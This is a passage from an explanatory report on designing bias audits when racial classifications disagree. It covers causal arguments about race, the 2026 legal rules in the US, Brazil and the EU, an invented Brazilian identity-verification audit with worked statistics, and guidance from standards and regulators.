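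An invented example gives the same overall rates. One department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, and neither treats men and women differently. If 60% of the men and 37.5% of the women apply to the first department and the rest apply to the second, the overall admission rates are 44% for men and 35% for women.

In the usual causal analysis, auditors treat department choice as an effect of sex, set it aside, and look for discrimination in the remaining gap. This requires what causal theorists call modularity, the ability to change one link, such as the one between sex and admission, without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If society steers women towards certain subjects, that steering may be part of being a woman there. An auditor who compares men and women only within departments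 would then remove part of what they are studying.

The objection applies even when everyone agrees on who belongs to each group. Workers and employers in Brazil, for example, nearly always agree about gender. An auditor who has chosen the right observer therefore still has to decide which differences between groups to control for.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) extends the argument to the perception of race. It cites research in which people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if the person pushing was Black, and another study in which people were more likely to classify someone as white if the person wore high-status clothes. So a manager's perception of a worker's race and judgment of the worker's conduct may influence each other. If the manager rates a worker as unreliable partly because he sees the worker as non-white,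 an auditor who compares only workers with equal reliability ratings will miss some of the bias.

They argue that a test for discrimination needs an account of what people perceive when they perceive race and a view about what treatment would be fair, not that such testing is impossible. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that the view about fairness is needed because calling an act discriminatory condemns it as well as describing it, so a causal comparison alone can't establish discrimination.

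#### Race as a cause made up of other things

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) argues that race can cause worse treatment even though nobody can change it without also changing some of the things that make it up. The paper's analogy is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson, and also because it is red. Nobody can change the object from red to blue without changing its exact shade, but its redness still explains the pecking.

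To use this approach, an auditor has to state which characteristics make up race in the setting under study. Changing those characteristics then counts as changing race. In an experiment that Mossé and colleagues discuss, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with Black- or white-sounding names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more requests for interviews. The experiment tests for racial discrimination if names are among the characteristics that make up race.

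Auditors can also use their framework to check whether a single number for the effect of race makes sense. "Red" usefully explains the bird's behaviour because every shade of red has the same effect. Suppose a Black-sounding name lowers a hiring model's score by 1 point and a photograph with darker skin lowers it by 9. The average of 5 points describes neither effect, so the auditor should report the two separately.

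Mossé and colleagues accept that someone still has to judge which comparison matters for fairness. So in practice both sides ask the auditor to state similar assumptions, and they disagree mainly about whether to call the result an effect of race. The dispute matters little to an auditor who only reports error rates by group, because any gap in those rates exists whatever race consists of. It matters more when the auditor controls for other characteristics or chooses a classification by tracing a path, because both steps depend on causal claims.

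### What the law allows as of December 2026

Official categories seldom match exactly how a harm occurs, but they let different organisations count people in the same way. The US federal standards aim to "ensure the comparability of race and ethnicity across Federal datasets", as quoted in CRS's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). With shared categories, a regulator can compare a company's staff with the local population, and a court can hear a claim without first debating the auditor's choice of groups. Such comparisons work less well across borders and over time because, as Were and colleagues point out, racial categories mean different things in different countries and their definitions change.

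#### United States

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the federal categories for race and ethnicity. OMB (2024) replaced the 1997 standards with ones that combine race and ethnicity in a single question and add a Middle Eastern or North African category. OMB (2025) confirmed that the new standards were in effect but gave agencies more time to adopt them. That December, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that officials were reviewing the changes and might not use them. OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans and did not change the other deadlines.

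The census is a separate issue. In September 2026, NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* reported a proposal to stop asking about race in the 2030 census. In December, Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* still described this as something the administration wanted rather than a decision it had made.

American auditors may also worry that classifying people by race is illegal. Mucher and colleagues argue that the constitutional limits apply when an institution uses race to distribute benefits or burdens, as Harvard did in the admissions case the Supreme Court decided in 2023. They point out that courts have long accepted tests for discrimination in housing and employment, and that New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it covers only the audit. A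 company that responded by adjusting applicants' scores according to race would be using race to distribute jobs.

#### Brazil

Brazil's general data-protection law of 2018, the LGPD, treats racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data. An organisation can use this data only with the person's specific consent or on another ground listed in the law. The law also allows the data-protection authority to audit automated decisions for discrimination if a company cites trade secrets to avoid explaining them.

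Brazil's Statute of Racial Equality of 2010 defines the Black population as people who declare themselves preto or pardo, or use a similar term. Since 2023, employers have also had to record workers' own classification. These rules suit an audit based on self-identification, but they don't give an auditor data on how managers perceive workers' race. An auditor who paid annotators to estimate those perceptions would be creating new data about racial origin, and would probably need a legal ground for that too.

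Congress has also been considering a general AI law, bill 2338/2023. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported in June that the Chamber of Deputies was still drafting its version and that progress depended on talks with the Senate. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. In June, a congressional committee approved a separate bill on AI consumers' rights that includes audits for algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), but this approval did not make it law. Auditors in Brazil should check whether the status of either bill has changed since then.

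#### European Union

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the clearest permission to use racial data in a bias audit. In force since July 2026, it amends the European Union's AI Act by adding Article 4a, which allows companies to use sensitive data, including data on racial or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The new article extends the permission to organisations that deploy those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems.

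The permission to use sensitive data is narrow. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the European Commission had proposed allowing its use where "necessary", but the Parliament and the Council insisted on "strictly necessary". *Article 4a*, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires a company to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and record why it was needed. The article creates no duty for deployers to look for bias, or for anyone to look for it in systems that aren't high-risk. High-risk systems are subject to separate duties, but the duties for hiring and credit systems won't apply until December 2027.

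Article 4a doesn't specify who should classify people. A company that wants both self-identification and annotators' labels will probably have to justify each as strictly necessary, which it can do by explaining how the harm occurs. Bringing in an outside auditor may be difficult because other parties aren't allowed to access the data. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If someone later argues that the audit used the wrong classification, the company may no longer have the records needed to regroup the same people.

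## How should an audit be designed and reported when classifications disagree?

An auditor who knows how a harm occurs can often say which classification fits it best. But people with a stake in the result may dispute the choice, especially if the auditor made it after seeing the data. A good procedure fixes the choice in advance and then shows how much the result depends on it:

1. State the harm, who suffers it, and how large a gap would matter.
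2. Name a primary classification, and the reason for it, before seeing any results.
3. Collect at least one other classification, on a random subsample if it is expensive.
4. Publish the cross-classification table, with the number of people in each cell.
5. Compute the gap for the same people under each classification.
6. Examine separately the people on whom the classifications disagree.

### An invented audit in Brazil

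Suppose a Brazilian bank opens accounts through an app that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity card. The harm is that the app rejects genuine customers. The bank wants to know whether this happens more often to negros (pretos and pardos together) than to brancos, and decides in advance that a gap above 1 percentage point would require action. It uses self-identification as the primary classification because the question is which customers lose access and the bank can compare its customers with the census.

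The auditor recruits 6,000 brancos, 3,000 pardos and 3,000 pretos, and each person tries the app once. A random third of each group also comes to an appointment, where three observers separately classify each person as branco, pardo or preto, and a colorimeter measures the lightness (L*) and hue angle (h*) of the person's skin. The auditor orders the three votes from branco to preto and uses the middle one, so a three-way split counts as pardo. The observers never see the selfies, because bad lighting could both cause the app to make errors and make a person look darker.

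This is the cross-classification table for the 4,000 people who came to an appointment, with the app's rejection rate in each cell.

| Self-identification | Observers: branco | Observers: negro |
|---|---|---|
| Branco | 1,800 people, 3.0% | 200 people, 6.0% |
| Negro | 400 people, 3.0% | 1,600 people, 7.0% |

The classifications disagree about 600 people. The 400 who identify as negro but look branco to the observers have the same rejection rate as undisputed brancos, which suggests that the app responds to something the observers can also see. The evidence from the other 200 is weaker because only 12 of them were rejected (6%, 95% confidence interval 3.5% to 10.2%).

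The next table gives each gap in percentage points, with its 95% interval. The auditor splits measured colour at cut-offs fixed in advance, an L* of 60 and an h* of 55°, and compares dark with light skin in the first row.

| Higher rejection rate for | Self-identification | Observers | Measured colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negros than brancos, or dark than light skin | 2.9 (1.6 to 4.2) | 3.9 (2.5 to 5.3) | 3.6 (2.2 to 5.0) |
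| Pretos than pardos | 1.6 (−0.5 to 3.7) | 4.6 (2.2 to 7.1) | not tested |
| Dark-yellow than dark-red skin | not tested | not tested | 3.7 (1.2 to 6.2) |

The plan also needs a rule for turning these intervals into conclusions:

- **Holds under all classifications:** every interval is entirely above 1 point.
- **Holds under some:** at least one interval is entirely above 1 point and at least one is not. The auditor names the classification whenever reporting the gap.
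- **Small under all:** every interval lies between −1 and 1 point.
- **Unresolved:** any other result.

The gap between negros and brancos holds under all three classifications, but the gap between pretos and pardos holds only under the observers' classification. The gap by hue has no equivalent in the census categories, so the auditor should report it as a finding about skin colour only.

A gap that is detected under only some classifications may still be about the same size under all of them. By self-identification, the gap between pretos and pardos could be as large as 3.7 points, which is also plausible under the observers' classification. To test whether the classification matters, the auditor can repeatedly draw random samples of the participants, with replacement, and compute how much the gap differs between the two classifications each time. For negros and brancos, that difference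 is 1.0 point, with an interval from about 0 to 1.9. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 600 people whose classification is disputed, so recruiting more people like them would reduce it most.

The headline figure should use all 12,000 people. Suppose the app rejected 3.3% of brancos, 5.7% of pardos and 7.1% of pretos. Counting pardos and pretos equally gives a gap of 3.1 points between negros and brancos. But Brazil has more than four times as many pardos as pretos, and weighting the two groups by their census shares lowers the gap to 2.7 points.

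### How many people does each group need?

The next table shows the uncertainty when a group's measured error rate is 5%. It uses Wilson's formula for the interval because the simpler textbook formula gives an impossible negative lower limit for the smallest group.

| People in the group | Errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 or 3 | 1.6% to 14.9% |
| 500 | 25 | 3.4% to 7.3% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 4.4% to 5.6% |

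With 50 people, an auditor can't distinguish a good system from one that fails one person in eight. With 500 in each of two groups, the interval for the gap between them still extends about 2.7 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

A random sample of 5,000 Brazilians would include about 510 pretos and 2,265 pardos. An auditor needs about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true error rates of 5% and 7%. A random sample would need more than 21,000 people to include that many pretos, so it is much cheaper to recruit a fixed number from each group. Dividing each group by sex roughly doubles the number to recruit, because the auditor then needs 2,200 women and 2,200 men from each group.

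Repeated attempts by the same people don't solve this. If 500 people each try the app ten times, the auditor has 5,000 attempts, but someone whose identity card has a poor photograph may fail all ten.

If the auditor can't recruit enough pretos, it makes sense to report negros as the main group and still publish the rate for pretos with its wide interval. If the rate is left out, readers could take that as evidence that there was no problem.

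#### A real audit with two measures

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products that match a selfie to an identity card, as the invented app does. The 3,991 American participants reported their race and chose their own skin tone on the Monk scale.

One product, which the researchers call Dingo, wrongly rejected 15.8% of people overall. Its false rejection rate was significantly higher for Black participants and for people with the darkest skin (shades 7 to 10), so grouping people by either race or skin tone would have revealed the problem. Another product, Wombat, worked unusually well for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, which showed up only when the researchers grouped people by race.

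The researchers used resampling to estimate how far the most extreme group's rate might differ from the overall rate by chance. They called a product inequitable if any group's rate differed by more than that margin. The best product, Marmot, had an overall rate of 10.5% and a margin of 4.5 points, so it could have rejected 7% of one group and 14% of another and still passed. "Equitable" here means that the researchers did not detect a gap, and they could have missed one large enough to matter.

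### Choosing groups after seeing the results

In the invented audit, rejection rates did not clearly differ between people who identified themselves as preto and pardo, but the app rejected people whom observers saw as preto almost twice as often as those they saw as pardo. Someone could choose to reassure the bank by reporting only the first result, or to alarm it by reporting only the second. Either report would be accurate but misleading.

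Searching through groupings can also make a gap appear where none exists. If a system treats everyone alike and an auditor tries 20 independent comparisons, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Real groupings overlap, which lowers that chance but doesn't remove it.

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) measured how much such choices can matter. They built 61,440 versions of a model that predicts whether low-income Americans have public health insurance, then evaluated each in 28 ways without changing its predictions. Each evaluation compared either nine racial groups or two (white people and everyone else), kept or dropped small groups, and used one of seven sets of people, such as residents of Los Angeles.

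The score was the largest gap between any two groups in true positive or false positive rates, from 0 (no gap) to 1. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical spread scored 0.638 in the standard evaluation and 0 in another.

Some of that spread probably comes from tiny groups. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and in a single county a group that small might contain one person, so its error rate could only be 0% or 100%. A minimum group size would probably have reduced the spread, but it would not remove the temptation to pick a favourable grouping.

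Simson and colleagues propose multiverse analysis, in which the auditor runs every reasonable combination of choices and publishes all the results. In the Brazilian audit, the auditor could repeat the analysis with each observer alone, with and without the split votes, and with several lightness cut-offs. The results would show whether a gap depends on one choice. But the method gives poor choices the same weight as good ones, so the auditor still needs a primary classification.

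According to *Same Model, Different People*, Cherian and Candès treat an audit as many tests at once and calculate limits that cover all groups together. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, recommend stating in advance how large a difference matters. They also show that the formula for the interval should be chosen in advance. In 2,000 simulated audits, changing only the formula raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376, but also the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43.

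Auditors should keep track of which group does worse. If they ignore the direction of the gap, random differences in either direction count as positive. For example, if a group of 500 people and a group of 2,000 both have a true rate of 50%, the gap measured this way averages about 2 percentage points.

An auditor can still search the data for badly served groups that were not defined in advance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes such a search in an audit of a model that detects enlarged hearts. Among the predefined groups, the largest disparity was for Black patients, whose true cases the model detected at a rate 13 percentage points above average. Across the groups the search discovered, that rate ranged from 10% to 98%.

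Much of that range may reflect where the model's cut-off fell, because only one discovered group differed significantly in how well the model ranked sick patients above healthy ones. Chance may also explain some of the differences, so the auditor should present the discovered groups as hypotheses and test them on new people, much as Shilova and colleagues did with their skin-tone cut-offs.

### What to disclose when labels are incomplete

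Changing the classification can change an audit's conclusion, but so can running the audit again. Tomar measured the effect of rerunning in a 2025 study of audits with missing race and sex labels. The audits used US census survey data to predict income, employment, health coverage and whether people had moved. Each compared an ordinary model with four methods meant to make it fairer, and recommended one of the five.

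Tomar then hid some of the labels from the methods, at random in some tests and mostly from smaller groups in others. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons with the complete-label audit. That figure alone doesn't show that missing labels are very disruptive, because the recommendation changed 53.8% of the time between two audits that had complete labels and differed only in their random seed.

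The comparison isn't quite fair, because changing the seed also changed the sample of people, while hiding labels did not. With the sample fixed, the baseline would be lower, and some of the missing-label results might exceed it. Tomar also used the complete labels to measure the gaps, so the study doesn't show that an auditor can measure gaps without them.

Hiding every label produced a change rate of 43.7% once Tomar counted identical models as one. Before that correction, the rate was 60.2%, which made hiding the labels seem worse than a rerun. The original rate was higher because, without labels, two of the fairness methods produced exactly the same predictions as the ordinary model, so an alphabetical rule determined which of the three was selected.

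Tomar uses these cases to argue for nine disclosures:

| Question | What the auditor should state |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | 1. Every method it could have recommended |
| | 2. The rule for choosing, including how it breaks ties |
| | 3. Which methods gave identical predictions |
| How much does the comparison mean? | 4. How often the result changes in a rerun with complete labels |
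| | 5. How many people have labels and how many are unknown |
| | 6. Whether labels are missing at random, and who lacks them |
| Who bears the cost? | 7. Gaps for combinations such as race and sex, beside the separate gaps |
| | 8. Accuracy for the worst-served group, beside overall accuracy |
| | 9. Which group that is, and how often it changes between reruns |

New York City already requires published audits of hiring tools to cover combinations of race and sex and to count people whose category is unknown. It also lets auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. A similar rule in Brazil could exclude both amarelos and indígenas, who together make up about 1% of the population.

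None of the nine disclosures covers who assigned the labels. When classifications disagree, the auditor should also report who assigned them, along with the instructions the classifiers followed and the cross-classification table.

A rerun baseline can also be used for disputed labels. The auditor of the bank's app could ask some participants for their category again a month later and have three new observers classify them. If changing the observers moves the gap by a point, the 1-point difference between self-identification and observer classification is no larger than the noise from changing observers.

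### Do existing standards ask for more than one measure?

ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024), the international standard for testing face recognition and other biometric systems across demographic groups, requires a written plan before the test. The plan must state the groups, how the tester will assign people to them, what size of difference is of interest and the target sample size. These are sensible protections against choosing groups after the test.

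The standard discusses both ethnicity and skin lightness, but its planning rules let the tester decide which variables to include. The rules don't require a second measure of a disputed variable. The standard also doesn't list hue as a variable. In practice, testers may use only one measure related to race. The laboratory iBeta tests for age, gender and skin tone on the Monk scale, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometrics testing to demographic bias*.

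ISO also advises against determining a person's group from the same image used to test the system, because a distorted lens could affect both the label and the match. Testers who cannot avoid this must document the possible effects. That requirement would apply to many audits of face datasets, because annotators label the test photographs themselves. ISO has listed the standard for revision since January 2025, so these rules may change.

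The US FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), goes further. It recommends at least 150 participants, a visual rating of each person's forehead on the Monk scale, and a colorimeter reading to calculate the individual typology angle (ITA). The manufacturer should also record each participant's reported race and ethnicity.

The device then has to pass under both skin measures. When true blood oxygen is between 70% and 85%, the average error must differ by less than 3.5 percentage points between any two of the three Monk groups. The same limit applies to the difference in error across 100° of ITA. Above 85% oxygen, both limits fall to 1.5 points. A third requirement covers overall accuracy. The draft sets no pass mark for reported race, and ITA doesn't capture redness, so there is no separate test by hue either.

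The manufacturer must show statistically that the gaps are below these limits, so a study with too few participants tends to fail. In the identity-verification study, by contrast, small groups widened the margin and made a product more likely to pass. An auditor who wants to certify that a system is fair should follow the oximeter approach. The draft is not binding, however, and FDA still listed it as a draft in April 2026.

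### What does a second classification cost?

Much of the work in an audit is reaching people. The earlier US guidance on oximeters recommended at least 10 participants, according to MedTech Dive, compared with 150 in the new draft. In the invented audit, the observers make 12,000 judgements, which take 100 hours at 30 seconds each. The colorimeter readings require 15-minute appointments. Limiting them to a third of the participants means 4,000 appointments, which take 1,000 hours, and saves 2,000 hours.

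The privacy risk is harder to estimate. Participants in the American identity-verification study gave researchers a selfie, a photo of their identity document, their address and their Social Security number, according to GSA, the federal agency that ran it. Fatima and colleagues report that the companies had to delete the data within 24 hours and that university researchers received only de-identified records. Recording several classifications for each person adds sensitive information to such a file. Even a published table can expose someone if a cell contains only one or two people, so the auditor may have to combine small cells.

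The auditor should also tell participants, before they consent, that strangers will judge their colour. In 1995, Datafolha interviewers classified people without telling them, which avoided embarrassment but denied them a choice. Being classified can hurt, as candidates refused under Brazil's racial quotas have said. The auditor can let people skip the classification and stay in the rest of the audit, and can tell them the result only if they ask.

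People who refuse may differ from those who accept. Light-skinned pardos who have had to defend their identity before might be especially likely to refuse, which would make the classifications seem to agree more than they do. The auditor should therefore report refusals by self-identified category. Dropouts cause a similar problem. Fatima and colleagues counted only people who completed the tests of all five products, and suggest that those who left may have been less comfortable with the technology.

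### When is one classification enough?

An auditor can use one classification when few people would change groups under another. Brazilian employers and workers, for example, disagree about gender in only about 2% of records.

A small pilot can show whether the remaining disagreements could overturn a result. Suppose a system rejects 30 of 1,000 people in one group and 100 of 1,000 in another, a gap of 7 percentage points, and a second classification would move at most 20 people each way. In the worst case, the 20 who leave the group with more rejections were all rejected and the 20 who replace them were all accepted. The gap then falls to 3 points, so the auditor can say which group is rejected more often without collecting the second classification for everyone.

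One classification is also enough for a narrow question, such as whether a new sensor has fixed an error on dark skin, or whether a chatbot's remarks offend users who identify as pardo. The audit's conclusion should then be limited to the group it measured.

A large gap under one well-chosen classification is also reason enough to start fixing a system, because people should not have to keep being harmed while an auditor recruits observers. A finding of no gap needs more support. If the bank's auditor had used only self-identification, the bank would have missed the higher rejection rate among people whom others see as preto, and might have concluded that pretos and pardos fared about equally.
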